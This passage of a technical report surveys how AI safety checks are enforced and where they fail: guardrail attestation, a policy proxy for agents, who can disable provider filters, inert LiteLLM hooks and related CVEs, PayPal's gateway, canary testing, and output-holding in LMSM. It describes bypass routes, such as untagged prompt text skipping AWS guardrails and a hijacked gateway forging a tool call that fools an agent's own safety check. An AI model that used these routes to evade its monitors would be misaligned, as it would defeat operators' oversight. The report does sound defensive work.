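A receipt also proves less about some stages than others. The verifier can check an address against the directory's statement, but it can't confirm that a classifier examined a message before signing "pass". *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get stronger evidence that a check ran. Public guardrail code runs in a hardware-protected environment, which signs a hash of that code together with a hash of the input and response. A user can then confirm that the declared code produced the response.

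In simulated tampering, verification caught all 10 changes to the guardrail code, all 100 changes to the signed document and all 100 changes to the response. Generating responses and running the guardrails took 25% to 38% longer inside the protected environment than outside it. The models in the experiment ran on outside services, so the signature covered the code that called them but not the models. One of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe messages. Jin and colleagues therefore warn that proof that a guardrail ran should not be advertised as proof of safety.

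### Rules that give the same result in any order

CONTINUITY connects separate components. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues at the data company Redpanda, 2026) instead puts all the stages in one proxy between an agent and its tools, so their order depends on the proxy's code. The paper's result concerns the rules within the stages.

The proxy first denies, holds or permits a call. It then narrows the request, for example by limiting the number of records. When the response comes back, the proxy filters the records, removes forbidden fields and masks sensitive text, in that order. Filtering has to come before removal because a filter may need a field that the agent must not see.

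Suppose the data's owner permits a query $q$ for up to $n$ records with the fields $F_S$. A rule for one particular agent adds the condition $t$, that records must belong to the agent's team, along with a limit of 100 records and a list of permitted fields $F_A$. The combined plan is

$$(q \wedge t,\ \min(n,100),\ F_S \cap F_A)$$

When two rules apply, a record must meet both conditions, the lower limit applies, and only fields on both lists remain. The order of the rules doesn't change the outcome. Adding a restriction can only narrow the plan or leave it unchanged, so an agent's own policy can't exceed what the owner allowed. This guarantee doesn't cover new permissions from the owner, which can widen the plan.

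Masking text is harder because the order of masks can matter. Suppose one mask hides account numbers and another hides any name that comes just before an account number. If the account number mask runs first, the name mask finds no number and leaves the name visible. The proxy always applies masks in one fixed order, with replacement text that can't trigger another mask. This makes the result repeatable but doesn't prove that the masks find every secret.

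The proofs depend on five groups of assumptions:

- The platform supplies the agent's true identity, and every request and response goes through the proxy.
- The policies, data descriptions and credentials stay fixed during the comparison, and a call without the owner's permission fails.
- Each stage does what its definition requires. In particular, combining two query conditions must enforce both.
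- Leaving out a field in an update must not change the stored value, and every limit on a written value must have a known restrictive direction.
- Any outside information used in a decision stays fixed while the proxy calculates the plan, and a held call sends nothing to the tool.

The third assumption failed during the evaluation. In 116 trials, the proxy combined the conditions and calculated the right plan, but the simulated database carried out a different query. In 65 of those trials, the database applied a broader filter than the plan required.

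In their main comparison, Millstone and colleagues tested four models on simulated versions of two business systems and counted how often protected data reached the agent or its answer, or a forbidden action went through. The rate was 57.6% when the agents had only written rules in their prompts and 0.2% with the proxy added. After pairing the tasks and weighting the scenarios equally, they estimated a reduction of 41.2 percentage points, or 40.5 without the 116 faulty trials. The share of requests fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, partly because the test included requests that policy was supposed to stop.

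The position of the check made a large difference. With one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a reviewer that read the agent's text after the tools had returned left the failure rate at 58.6%, compared with zero for the proxy. The reviewer could replace an unsafe answer, but it ran too late to undo an action or keep data from the agent.

### Effects that never reach the last stage

Both systems depend on covering every route. Zheng and Yang prove that a single reachable route around the finality sink breaks their guarantee for that kind of effect, however good the checks on the normal route are. When they stopped requiring every effect to use the sink, the alternative route produced its effect immediately, even though every signature check on the normal route still worked.

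A skipped check can lead to a refusal only if some component demands proof of that check before acting. A mail server that accepts messages without a permit will send them whether or not the earlier stages ran. Millstone and colleagues keep the tool's credential inside the proxy, so an agent that finds another route to the tool still lacks the credential unless it has obtained one elsewhere. Zheng and Yang advise operators to test which effects an agent can produce, not only the tools registered for it.

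## Who can switch the filter off in hosted services and self-run assistants

The people who build and run a system can often switch off one of its checks. Every request then still follows the prescribed order but goes through one fewer check.

A safeguard is architectural for anyone who can't remove it without replacing part of the system, and optional for anyone who can leave it out or change a setting. Calling a filter "built in" therefore means little without saying who can't remove it. At the insurance company, the employee who types a question can't remove the output check, but the developer who wrote the assistant could delete the line of code that calls it. An administrator of the company's cloud account may be able to overrule the developer, and whoever operates the machine, which in a hosted service is the provider, can usually overrule the administrator.

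### Four hosted services

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares how four providers filter the output of the models they host, based on their documentation as of May 2026.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets customers of Bedrock, its model-hosting service, define a "guardrail", a set of filters with thresholds they choose. According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a developer applies a guardrail by including its identifier and version in the request. Unless an administrator has arranged otherwise, a request without the identifier reaches the model without that check.

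OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free, separate service that classifies text. It checks only the text that a developer's code sends to it, before or after the model produces an answer, and that code also has to act on the result. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents includes checks on inputs, outputs and tools, but the developer has to build those in too.

Google's Vertex AI has optional filters for hate speech, dangerous content, harassment and sexually explicit material, each with five possible thresholds. Its filters for child sexual abuse material and personal data cannot be adjusted.

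Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers and can slow, suspend or end a customer's access. When it stops a response, the application receives a refusal code. Ansari describes this enforcement as opaque. If customers can't see which checks examined a message, they have to trust that Anthropic ran them. Suspension also comes after the exchange that prompted it, so it can't provide the verdict that the guarantee requires before release.

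| Safeguard | Who can remove or weaken it | For whom it is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AWS guardrail that the caller names | Developer, administrator, AWS | End user |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | Developer, OpenAI | End user |
| Vertex adjustable thresholds | Developer, Google | End user |
| Vertex fixed filters | Google | All customers |
| Anthropic server-side enforcement | Anthropic | All customers |

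Model developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who can fine-tune a model, or train it further on new examples, may be able to undo this. Ansari cites work by Qi and colleagues demonstrating this, and rates output filtering as inadequate against a fine-tuner of medium or high capability. Controls outside the model can survive fine-tuning, which is a good reason to put a required check there.

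Who can switch the filter off also depends on how the customer reaches the model. OpenAI says that customers who use its models on Bedrock manage access through their AWS account, along with the Bedrock controls that apply. On Vertex, Google checks pictures sent to Anthropic's models for suspected abuse images, separately from Anthropic's own filtering. A guardrail that a company requires in Bedrock therefore does not check what its staff send to an OpenAI model through an account bought directly from OpenAI.

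### How AWS turns an option into a requirement

Since March 2025, AWS administrators have been able to block any model call that doesn't name a particular guardrail. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces IAM Policy-based enforcement to deliver safe AI interactions* (2025) shows how to do this with an access policy for a role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program can use. One of the policy's two main statements allows the role to call a model if the request names the required guardrail. The other denies the call if the request names a different guardrail or none.

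The prohibition is necessary because AWS combines the permissions from all of a role's policies. If another policy gave the role unrestricted access to models, it would allow unfiltered calls despite the conditional permission. An explicit prohibition overrides every permission. The developer still has to include the guardrail's identifier in each request, but omitting it now produces an error instead of an unchecked answer. The administrator who wrote the policy can still remove the filter.

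It also matters which version of the guardrail the policy allows. Each guardrail has an editable draft and fixed numbered versions. If the policy allows the draft, anyone who can edit it can weaken the filter without changing its name. The management role described in AWS's *Set up permissions to use Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* can edit and delete any guardrail in the account, whereas a developer needs only permission to apply one. If the policy allows every numbered version, a caller can choose an older one that may be weaker. Requiring one specific numbered version prevents both problems.

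AWS described two limits to this method. One was that callers could tag the parts of a prompt for the guardrail to check, and it ignored the rest. Such a request specified the right guardrail and passed the access policy, yet some of its text reached the model unchecked. The guardrail still checked the whole response.

The other limit concerned services that make several model calls on a user's behalf, such as Bedrock's agent service. Some of those calls didn't include the guardrail, so the access policy blocked them and the service stopped working. AWS advised customers to use a separate role for these services that doesn't require the guardrail. That restores the service by creating an exemption of the kind Anderson warned about.

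Auditors can search for such exemptions with an automated rule from the monitoring company Datadog, *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation*. The rule flags access policies that permit model calls without requiring a guardrail. It covers calls to Bedrock agents, so it should flag the exempt role too.

### Guardrails that the caller doesn't have to name

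In April 2026, AWS released a stronger form of enforcement in which Bedrock adds the guardrail itself. An administrator of a company's management account, which sits above its other AWS accounts, can choose a guardrail, and Bedrock applies it to model calls from all of them. An administrator of a single account can do the same for that account.

AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), a guide to the preview version, describes what happens when the organization, the account and the developer have each chosen a guardrail. All three guardrails run and the strictest setting takes precedence, so developers can add restrictions but can't loosen those set by the account or organization. AWS requires an organization-wide guardrail to belong to the management account and to have a fixed version number. By default, nobody can delete a guardrail while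 an enforcement setting refers to it.

The rule against deletion addresses a failure that the security company Trend Micro describes in Bedrock agents. If someone deletes an agent's guardrail, the agent loses its filtering without any warning, but its configuration keeps the guardrail's identifier. An audit that reads only the configuration will wrongly show the agent as protected, so the auditor also has to look up the guardrail itself.

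Administrators can still limit what gets checked. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*, they can exclude particular models from enforcement and choose whether to check the whole prompt or only what the caller has tagged. AWS calls checking the whole prompt the safer default for administrators who don't want to rely on callers. In the preview guide, AWS told administrators to set the tags to "ignore" so that callers couldn't avoid the check. But the sample policy directly below that advice set them to "honor", which would have let callers decide what was checked if an administrator copied it.

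Administrators must set up enforcement in every region where they want it. AWS's instructions for testing it list four model calls, all from Bedrock's original interface. A second AWS endpoint accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use. An administrator who wants to claim that every call is filtered should test that endpoint too, and do so in each region. The claim also depends on the service keeping administrators' permissions away from developers. The next section describes permission flaws in the LiteLLM gateway.

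AWS warns that a malformed guardrail identifier in the settings makes all Bedrock calls in the target organization fail, so this error blocks calls rather than letting them through unchecked.

Enforcing the filter also doesn't make it more accurate. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026), the safeguards block "up to 88%" of harmful content. Even at that best rate, about one harmful item in eight gets through when nobody has bypassed the guardrail.

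### enclawed, a hardened assistant gateway

People who run an assistant on their own machine may have no administrator above them and no provider who controls the filter. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant of this kind, connects language models to chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and loads community plug-ins without verifying who published them. Metere (2026) built and tested a modified version for banks, hospitals and other regulated organizations, and describes it in *enclawed*.

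Metere argues that switching off unwanted modules in the settings isn't enough, because an upgrade or a new plug-in can switch them back on. Earlier drafts therefore recommended deleting 78 modules for cloud services from the source code, which would make them unreachable.

The May 2026 version of the paper repeats this argument, but it no longer matches the software. enclawed now includes the cloud modules and, in its strict mode, loads them only if they have a valid signature. Metere made the change to take in updates from OpenClaw without repeating the deletions, and to give people using the permissive mode the full range of modules. Metere says the unsafe state is still unreachable, but that claim is now weaker because it depends on the signature check working. When the modules were deleted, they couldn't run even if every check failed.

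That check comes before the plug-in loader runs any plug-in code. Adding a security plug-in to OpenClaw wouldn't achieve the same thing, because the unverified loader would load that plug-in too. At startup, enclawed reads each module's manifest, a short file that names the module, its publisher and its capabilities. It confirms that the signature matches the manifest, that the signing key is on a list of trusted keys, and that the key is allowed to approve modules for data of that sensitivity. In strict mode, enclawed then locks the list of keys so a plug-in can't add its own.

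The example manifest in the paper doesn't contain a hash of the module's code, and the signature covers only the manifest. Someone could therefore change the code without invalidating the signature, and the change would go undetected unless another part of the loader checks for it. Including a hash of the code in the signed manifest would fix this. Metere describes a stricter procedure for "skills", small packages of instructions and scripts, in which enclawed analyses the current source again each time it loads a skill that claims the highest level of verification.

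An environment variable, which enclawed reads from the operating system when it starts, selects strict or permissive mode. Nobody can change the mode until the next restart. In permissive mode, the default, an unsigned module loads with a warning. This design is hard to reconcile with Metere's own arguments that "defaults are policy" and that compliance should not depend on a configuration an operator can revert.

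### What the tests covered and what the operator can still do

Metere ran 356 tests, 95 of which simulated attacks, and enclawed passed them all in about a second. The simulated attacks included forged signatures, altered logs, attempts to replace the trusted keys, and plug-ins built to bypass the network restrictions. Work on the tests exposed bugs, including one that would have let code running after startup replace the trusted keys with an attacker's. Metere added the lock to prevent this.

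The results are good evidence that enclawed stops the attacks that Metere, its author, anticipated. They are weaker evidence that it stops other attacks, and the paper reports no outside testing. Most of the defences are against hostile plug-ins and hostile text. The threat model assumes a single user who already holds the organization's highest level of trust, so it doesn't treat that user as an attacker.

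An operator with full control of the machine can restart enclawed in permissive mode, add a signing key before the key list locks, change the source code, or run ordinary OpenClaw instead. Moving the checks into the kernel, as Son did, wouldn't prevent this, because the operator controls the kernel too.

The first log entry at each startup records the mode, so a restart in permissive mode leaves evidence. But the operator also controls the log file. Hashes link the entries, as in Anima OS, so a change in the middle can be detected, but Metere acknowledges that they can't show whether someone has deleted the latest entries. Sending the records to a separate machine or to storage that nobody can overwrite solves this problem.

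Preventing someone from switching the filter off, like detecting it, requires something outside the machine. A hospital could keep its patient records on a server that accepts connections only from computers its administrators manage. A doctor could still run an unfiltered assistant at home, but it would have no access to the records. The doctor then couldn't use an assistant on the records without the filter, though the hospital's administrators could still switch it off.

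### Why people want a switch

Filters refuse legitimate requests, and even a low error rate can affect many people. The invented service from earlier receives 1,000,000 requests a day, 1% of them harmful, and its check catches nine in ten of the harmful ones. If the check also refuses 1% of harmless requests, it stops 9,000 harmful requests and 9,900 harmless ones each day. A company in that position will want to adjust the filter and may want to turn it off while doing so.

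A new rule is especially likely to cause trouble. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, the documentation for a gateway that can call AWS's guardrails, recommends running new rules in a detection-only mode first. The gateway logs what each rule would have caught, and the operator checks the log for false alarms before letting the rule block anything. This is a sensible way to introduce a rule, but matching messages still go through until the operator changes the setting. The log may therefore show that a check ran and found a problem even though the message was not blocked.

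Some people also need material that a general filter blocks. Claims staff at the insurance company may have to summarise a violent assault, which a violence filter could block. They need only a different threshold, not an unfiltered model. AWS lets a company attach different guardrails to different groups of accounts, so the claims department could have its own. But the strictest setting takes precedence, so the department can't loosen a company-wide guardrail itself. An administrator of the management account has to make the exception.

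Emergencies are the strongest argument for letting someone switch the filter off. When a malformed identifier in the policy stops every Bedrock call in a company, someone has to be able to repair the policy quickly. Correcting the identifier restores service and keeps the filter on. If it is faster to remove the policy, which also restores service but turns the filter off, a tired engineer may well do that instead and may not put the policy back afterwards.

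### Limits on the switch

The usual response is to keep the switch but limit its use, for example by requiring a second person's approval. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended mechanisms that need two keys, because then a single accident or breach of trust isn't enough to open them. Similarly, according to Ansari, a customer that wants to keep its content out of OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs needs OpenAI's approval, so the customer can't approve its own request.

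The approval has to be built into the mechanism rather than left to a rule in a handbook. enclawed has an approval queue that can hold an agent's action until a person allows or denies it, but Metere doesn't apply the queue to the choice of mode. Whoever starts the program makes that choice alone. Someone running an assistant at home may have no second person to ask.

Exceptions should also expire by default, so that the filter comes back on even if everyone forgets about them. Otherwise a temporary exception may last six months without anyone noticing. Expiry also makes it safer to let one engineer switch the filter off alone at night, provided that the exception lasts an hour and covers only the affected application, and that the system immediately notifies a colleague. If an hour without the filter is too dangerous, the company can keep that application offline instead.

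Finally, each change needs a record that the person making it can't edit. AWS's audit service, CloudTrail, records guardrail configurations and enforcement actions. The guarantee requires a passing verdict from every check on a list, so if someone removes a check, it can still hold for those that remain. If the list is empty, the guarantee holds for every request because no check is required. An auditor therefore has to know which checks were on the list when each message went out, and who had changed the list.

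## Safety hooks in the LiteLLM gateway that were called but checked nothing

A check can stay enabled and still examine nothing. In April 2026, a contributor to the vulnerability database VulDB reported this fault in two safety checks of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway from BerriAI. LiteLLM gives applications a single interface to more than 100 model providers. Companies that run it can manage their provider keys, budgets, access rules and content filters together, so it is an obvious place for a mediation pipeline.

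LiteLLM runs many of its checks as hooks, functions that the gateway calls at fixed points in each request. LiteLLM's *Modify / Reject Incoming Requests* describes a hook that runs before the model call, another that runs in parallel with it, and separate hooks for streamed and complete answers. A pre-call hook can change the request, reject it or return it unchanged. The parallel hook saves time, but the prompt may already have gone to the provider before the hook rejects it. A rule about what may leave the company therefore belongs in a pre-call hook.

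### A label that never matched

When LiteLLM calls a pre-call hook, it passes a label for the type of call, because a filter for chat text may not apply to an audio file. Eric-c (2026) reports in *litellm <= 1.82.5 Incorrect Authorization (CWE-863)* that the banned-keyword hook and the hook for Microsoft's Azure content-safety service scanned a prompt only if its label was "completion". Ordinary chat requests were labeled "acompletion" (the "a" presumably stands for "asynchronous"), so both hooks returned without scanning them.

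LiteLLM called both hooks in the correct order, before the model, but the assumption that a called hook runs its check was false. A hook that lets a request through issues no verdict and returns the request unchanged, whether or not it has scanned it. A safer gateway would apply fail-safe defaults and refuse any request that lacked an explicit verdict from a required check.

The logs could also mislead an operator. In a 2025 copy of LiteLLM's Azure hook, the code writes a debugging message when the hook starts, before it compares the labels. With detailed logging on, each unscanned chat request would have produced a line showing that the hook ran.

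Red Hat's page on the flaw, *CVE-2026-12797*, says that administrators believe their blocklist and content-safety checks are active when no validation runs. In one respect this is worse than having no filter, because a company that knows it has none can add one elsewhere or keep the assistant away from sensitive work.

Nobody has explained publicly how the mismatch arose. A copy of LiteLLM's code from April 2025 includes a function that translates "acompletion" into "completion", apparently for hooks like these. If a later release stopped using that function, the hooks would have broken without anyone editing them. The example hook in LiteLLM's current documentation still lists "completion" among the possible labels, but not "acompletion". If the gateway still sends "acompletion", a developer who follows the example could repeat the mistake.

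### No agreement on severity, versions or a fix

The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-12797 in CVE, the public catalogue of known security flaws. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates such flaws from 0 to 10. The official record, VulDB's *BerriAI litellm Completions banned_keywords.py async_pre_call_hook authorization* (2026), gives scores from 5.3 to 6.5, depending on the version of the scoring system. Red Hat counts only a small loss of integrity, so its score is 4.3, whereas VulDB also counts small losses of confidentiality and availability.

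OSV's *CVE-2026-12797* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, has a score of 2.1. VulDB's score is 5.3, though both are derived from the same ratings. OSV's score is probably lower because it accounts for the only known exploit being a demonstration.

VulDB also misleadingly describes the flaw as one that a remote attacker exploits by manipulating the prompt. According to Eric-c's account, no manipulation is necessary. The filter would also have missed a banned word that an employee typed by mistake.

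The affected versions are also uncertain. The CVE record lists 1.82.0 to 1.82.5, while OSV adds every earlier version. If the translation function was working in 2025, OSV's range is too wide.

It is also unclear which release, if any, fixed the hooks. PT Security's *PT-2026-51211 · Berriai · Litellm* (2026) recommends version 1.82.6 or later, but that may just be the next number after the last version in the report. It also suggests temporarily restricting access to the hook function, which wouldn't help because that function is the safety check itself. Red Hat's *Bug 2491142 (CVE-2026-12797)* (2026) still listed no fixed version two days after the flaw was published, and the references in the CVE record include neither a patch nor a statement from BerriAI.

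LiteLLM has published posts about several other security flaws, but no post title up to 23 November 2026 mentions this one. A post in July announced 38 security fixes, which may include one for this flaw. Without a statement from the maintainers, an operator can find out whether the flaw is fixed only by sending a banned word and checking whether the gateway blocks it.

### Other checks that never ran

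Older versions of LiteLLM accepted a setting that pointed to a hook's class, the template for the hook, instead of a working copy made from it. According to LiteLLM's documentation, the gateway then started normally, served traffic and "never ran your hooks", with no error or log line. Newer versions report the mistake when they load the settings.

*fix(security): fix prompt injection detection* (xr843, March 2026) reported a similar fault in a check that uses a language model to detect prompt injections, which are attempts to override the assistant's instructions. The gateway called that kind of hook only on components of one class, and the check belonged to another, so it could never run. For an operator who had enabled the check, the only sign of the fault might have been the absence of charges for the extra model calls.

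The proposed repair would have restored one check, but Greptile, an automated code reviewer, found that it would also let callers skip the gateway's other prompt-injection check by setting an opt-out flag. Until then, that second check had ignored the flag.

Another fix proposed to LiteLLM (2026) that month was for guardrails that an operator attaches to a particular model. These guardrails ran on streamed answers but not on answers sent all at once, because only the streaming code added them to the list of checks to run. Testing only streamed answers would not have revealed the fault.

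### Five flaws in the gateway's access controls

Other LiteLLM flaws disclosed in 2026 broke other parts of the guarantee. One of them, CVE-2026-59821, was a failure of coverage involving guardrails that administrators write themselves in Python. The endpoint for testing this code validated it and restricted what it could do, but according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026), the endpoints that installed it for real use did neither. Someone with permission to install guardrails could therefore run any code inside the gateway and reach its secrets. If the operator hadn't set a master key, the gateway could treat any caller as an administrator.

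Averlon's *CVE-2026-59822* describes a flaw in LiteLLM's endpoint for MCP tools. After a caller's key failed validation, a fallback for another login method could replace the failure with an empty identity and let the request through to the tools. The key check worked correctly, but the gateway failed open because later code discarded the result.

CVE-2026-49468 was a binding failure in which the gateway checked permission for one route and served another. Two parts of the program determined the requested route separately, and the part that checked permissions relied on a header the caller controlled, so an outsider could reach management functions without logging in.

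INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49468* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists severity scores of 9.5 and 9.8 for this flaw. GitLab adds that most deployments were safe because a load balancer or similar server in front of the gateway usually validates the header. LiteLLM published its own account of the flaw and added more protection in later releases. VPN Central's *Critical LiteLLM Flaw Can Allow Authentication Bypass Through Host Header Injection* advises anyone who exposed an older version to replace the keys created while it was exposed and review the management logs.

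Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes two failures of tamper resistance. Users could create keys with a list of permitted routes. The list was meant to restrict the key, but the gateway also used it to grant access and didn't check what users put in it (CVE-2026-47101). Anyone who could reach the function for editing user records could change their own role (CVE-2026-47102). Together, the flaws let a low-privilege user become an administrator and control everyone's guardrails.

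In Obsidian's demonstration, an attacker who had taken over the gateway forged a tool call in the model's answer to a coding agent. The attacker also altered the information that the agent's own safety check relied on, so the agent approved the call. A second check downstream didn't help, because its input came through the same compromised gateway.

| Flaw | What failed | Published scores | Fixed in |
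|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-12797 | Execution of the check | 2.1 to 6.5 | Unconfirmed |
| CVE-2026-59821 | Coverage | 2.1 to 7.2 | 1.82.0 |
| CVE-2026-59822 | Failing closed | 8.2 | 1.84.0 |
| CVE-2026-49468 | Binding | 9.5 to 9.8 | 1.84.0 |
| CVE-2026-47101 and 47102 | Tamper resistance | 9.9, combined with a third flaw | 1.83.14 |

The severity scores for CVE-2026-59821 vary widely because of a disagreement about its effect. LiteLLM's advisory gave it 2.1, while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* gives it 7.2 because running arbitrary code compromises the whole gateway. A company that upgraded to 1.82.0 to fix this flaw would have installed the first version that the CVE record lists as having hooks that checked nothing.

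These scores rank flaws by what an attacker could gain, so the inert hooks belong near the bottom. But the hooks arguably undermine the claim that every prompt passes a check more than any other flaw in the group. They failed on every ordinary chat request without any attacker, whereas the flaw that scored 9.8 put few deployments at risk.

Obsidian attributes the chain of flaws it describes to an assumption at every layer that "someone earlier already checked". A fixed order encourages that assumption, but the assumption is safe only if coverage, binding and tamper resistance also hold.

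### PayPal's gateway

PayPal built its own gateway after trying an existing one that didn't meet its needs. Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, describe its design and report the company's own figures for it. The gateway runs on Envoy, a widely used open-source proxy that passes each request through filters in a fixed order. A request for text goes through these phases:

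1. When the headers arrive, a separate program called the control service notes the request's format and the caller's credential.
2. Envoy holds the body of the request while the control service authenticates the caller, identifies the model, checks access, obtains the provider's credential and checks rate and spending limits.
3. A filter inside Envoy translates the request into the provider's format, and Envoy sends it.
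4. The same filter translates the answer piece by piece as it comes back.
5. At the end of the answer, the control service calculates the cost and records it.

If the control service is down, Envoy rejects the request. An error in the access policy also leads to a refusal. If a required data-protection check can't finish, the prompt doesn't leave the company. A gateway with invalid settings won't start. If a policy update fails to load, the gateway keeps enforcing the last good version. The metrics service, which only observes traffic, fails open.

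One of PayPal's precautions guards against the kind of mistake that disabled LiteLLM's hooks. The control service and the translation filter are written in different programming languages and communicate through shared labels. A single file defines those labels, and tests in both languages check each side's copy against it, so a mismatch stops the build. A similar file and tests for LiteLLM's call types would probably have exposed the difference between "completion" and "acompletion" before release.

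PayPal still had a silent failure of its own, because Envoy discards metadata from an outside service without an error unless the configuration explicitly allows it. Every usage-record field that depended on this metadata was empty. The problem appeared only in an end-to-end test against a real copy of Envoy.

The gateway also checks less content than a reader might expect from its list of phases. It looks for sensitive data only in applications whose data requires it, and its detector can miss some. By default, the control service does not read the model's answer, so it does not check output. Sasidharan and colleagues list further safety controls as future work. The translation filter rewrites requests after the control service has approved them, so binding depends on the translation preserving what the control service checked.

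Sasidharan and colleagues report that the gateway serves more than 12,000 developers, handles about 200 billion tokens a day and has 99.999% availability by PayPal's own measure. If availability is measured by time, that allows about five minutes of downtime a year. In a benchmark at more than 2,200 requests per second, the gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds per request, and no more than 11 milliseconds for 99% of requests. The benchmark used a simulated model and a single shared credential, and did not include translating answers.

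These figures are good evidence that a gateway can fail closed without becoming slow or unreliable, but they aren't evidence that all AI traffic goes through it. Sasidharan and colleagues write that "governed AI traffic" now goes through a single entry point, but traffic that bypasses the gateway isn't governed, so this would be true however much traffic bypassed it. The gateway does keep the providers' keys from its callers, which makes it harder to bypass.

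### A marker that the gateway must block

LiteLLM's *Enterprise Features* uses "hello" as the forbidden word in its example of the banned-keyword hook. An operator who copied that example and sent "hello" through the running gateway would have seen immediately that the hook wasn't checking messages.

A test of the hook by itself could easily miss this bug, because the programmer has to supply the label for the call type and may wrongly believe it is "completion". xr843's notes mention existing tests that use "acompletion" with the prompt-injection hook, so someone had thought of the right label for that check. The hooks for banned keywords and Azure needed the same test. Sending a test request through the whole gateway avoids the problem because the gateway supplies the label.

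To test every check this way, the operator adds a marker, a meaningless string that no real user would type, to the list of forbidden content. A program outside the gateway sends the marker through every endpoint and call type at regular intervals and alerts someone if it gets through.

Each check needs its own marker. If three checks all forbid the same string, the first one blocks it and the other two could be inert without anyone noticing. With separate markers, only the check under test can stop the request. For $E$ endpoints, $M$ call modes (streamed and complete answers, for example) and $K$ checks, the number of tests is

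$$N = E \times M \times K = 6 \times 2 \times 3 = 36$$

A single shared marker would need only 12 tests, but all 12 could succeed with two of the three checks doing nothing.

The operator should also send one harmless request for each endpoint and mode, and confirm that all 12 go through. Otherwise an outage that blocks every request would look like perfect filtering. That brings the total to 48 requests, or 1,152 a day if the program runs every hour. Some combinations may not exist, since an endpoint may not support streaming. Marking those as not applicable by hand is better than letting the program skip them, because a program that skips tests on its own can hide a new gap.

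The number of marker tests grows if the checks vary between users. LiteLLM offers different guardrails for each key or team, so five teams with their own settings would need 180 tests instead of 36. Message formats also matter, because the 2025 copy of the Azure hook scanned a message only if its content was a single string. An operator could run the full set of tests after each upgrade or change of settings, and a smaller set every hour.

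Output checks are harder to test, because the marker has to come from the model. A real model may not repeat it exactly, and an input check might block the prompt that asks for it. A simulated model that always returns the marker solves both problems. PayPal already uses a simulated provider for its end-to-end tests.

Classifiers have no list to which an operator can add a marker, so the tester needs a sample text that the classifier reliably refuses. Even a working classifier may occasionally let that text through. If one of the three checks is a classifier that catches the sample 99% of the time, its 12 tests, run hourly, would raise about three false alarms a day. Requiring three misses in a row on the same route before alerting would reduce false alarms to about one in nine years, if the errors are independent. The program would still detect an inert hook within three hours, because an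 inert hook misses every time.

Similar tests can cover access checks. A request with an invalid key should fail at every endpoint, and so should an ordinary user's attempt to gain an administrator's role. The test account should have ordinary permissions. LiteLLM exempts administrators from its route checks, so a test from an administrator's account would not show whether those checks work for everyone else.

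## Holding a model's output until its checks have finished

Holding text until its checks have finished is harder for answers than for prompts. A prompt reaches the gateway complete, so a check can process all of it before the model receives it. A check can't evaluate a whole answer until the model has generated the last token, and if the service streams the answer, the user may have read most of it by then.

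Checking only the opening of an answer is not enough. If the insurance company's assistant writes "The customer's account number is", the text so far is harmless, but the next few tokens could reveal the number. To satisfy the hold premise, the service has to hold some text back, and every token it holds back makes the user wait.

### Three requirements for releasing text

*Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, LMSM, that holds output inside the software that runs the model. Its checks use the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing each token, rather than the text. One kind of check is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise harmful content from those activations.

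LMSM has three requirements, which apply however a check reaches its judgement:

- Evidence and decisions stay with the request that produced them.
- The system runs the checks that the policy declares, and records for each request whether they completed, were never reached or failed.
- No token goes out before the checks required for it have completed, and their outcome decides what goes out.

A check is "never reached" if, for example, it is due after 64 tokens and the answer ends after 40. The operator decides in advance whether to release or refuse such answers. A check has "failed" if the model processed a token but the data for the check never arrived, or if the check was due and didn't run. When a check fails, the user gets a fixed refusal. LiteLLM's inert hooks left no record of either outcome.

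The record is necessary because the software that serves models can skip a check without causing an error. It may replay recorded operations on the graphics processor without running the Python code where a developer would normally put a check. It may also reuse stored results for the beginning of a prompt. LMSM therefore puts its data collection among the recorded operations and stamps each set of activations with the current step number. If the stamp is out of date, the collection didn't run, and LMSM refuses the affected requests.

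### Many requests in one changing batch

The first requirement is harder to meet than it sounds because a busy server processes many requests at once. At each step, it computes the next token for perhaps 32 requests, each in its own row of a shared batch. When one request finishes, a new one takes its row.

Suppose row 7 holds an employee's summary of a complaint. When the summary ends, a colleague's question about bank details takes the row. If the safety system files its evidence by row, the colleague's request starts with the evidence from the summary. The system might then release a harmful answer or refuse a harmless one because of evidence from someone else's request. LMSM instead files evidence under the request's identifier, much as logs use correlation IDs. It starts each request with an empty record and deletes the record when the request ends.

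Zhang and colleagues measured what happens without these two precautions. They submitted 852 prompts twice each and left the detectors and rules unchanged. Ordinary traffic alone changed 904 of the 1,704 decisions, and the system released 878 answers to HarmBench prompts that it had refused before.

That test used a policy that evaluates the evidence after every token. A second policy, which evaluates it once after 64 tokens, refused the affected requests because their records showed that data or an evaluation was missing. A good record of which checks ran can therefore prevent harm even when the evidence has been mixed up.

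With both precautions in place, no evidence or decision reached the wrong request in 37,488 runs. The system refused to start in all 11 unsupported configurations that Zhang and colleagues tried. When they deliberately removed data from 416 requests, each user would have received only the fixed refusal.

An auditor who repeats a request in the server's normal mode may not get the original decision, even though the checks ran properly. In that mode, the two copies of a prompt received different decisions in 0.8% to 6.3% of pairs under the probe policies. The processor's arithmetic depends slightly on which requests share a batch, and this can change the decision in a borderline case. In a slower mode that removes this effect, the checks also ran properly, and the decisions matched in all 5,964 pairs.

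### What LMSM checks and what it costs

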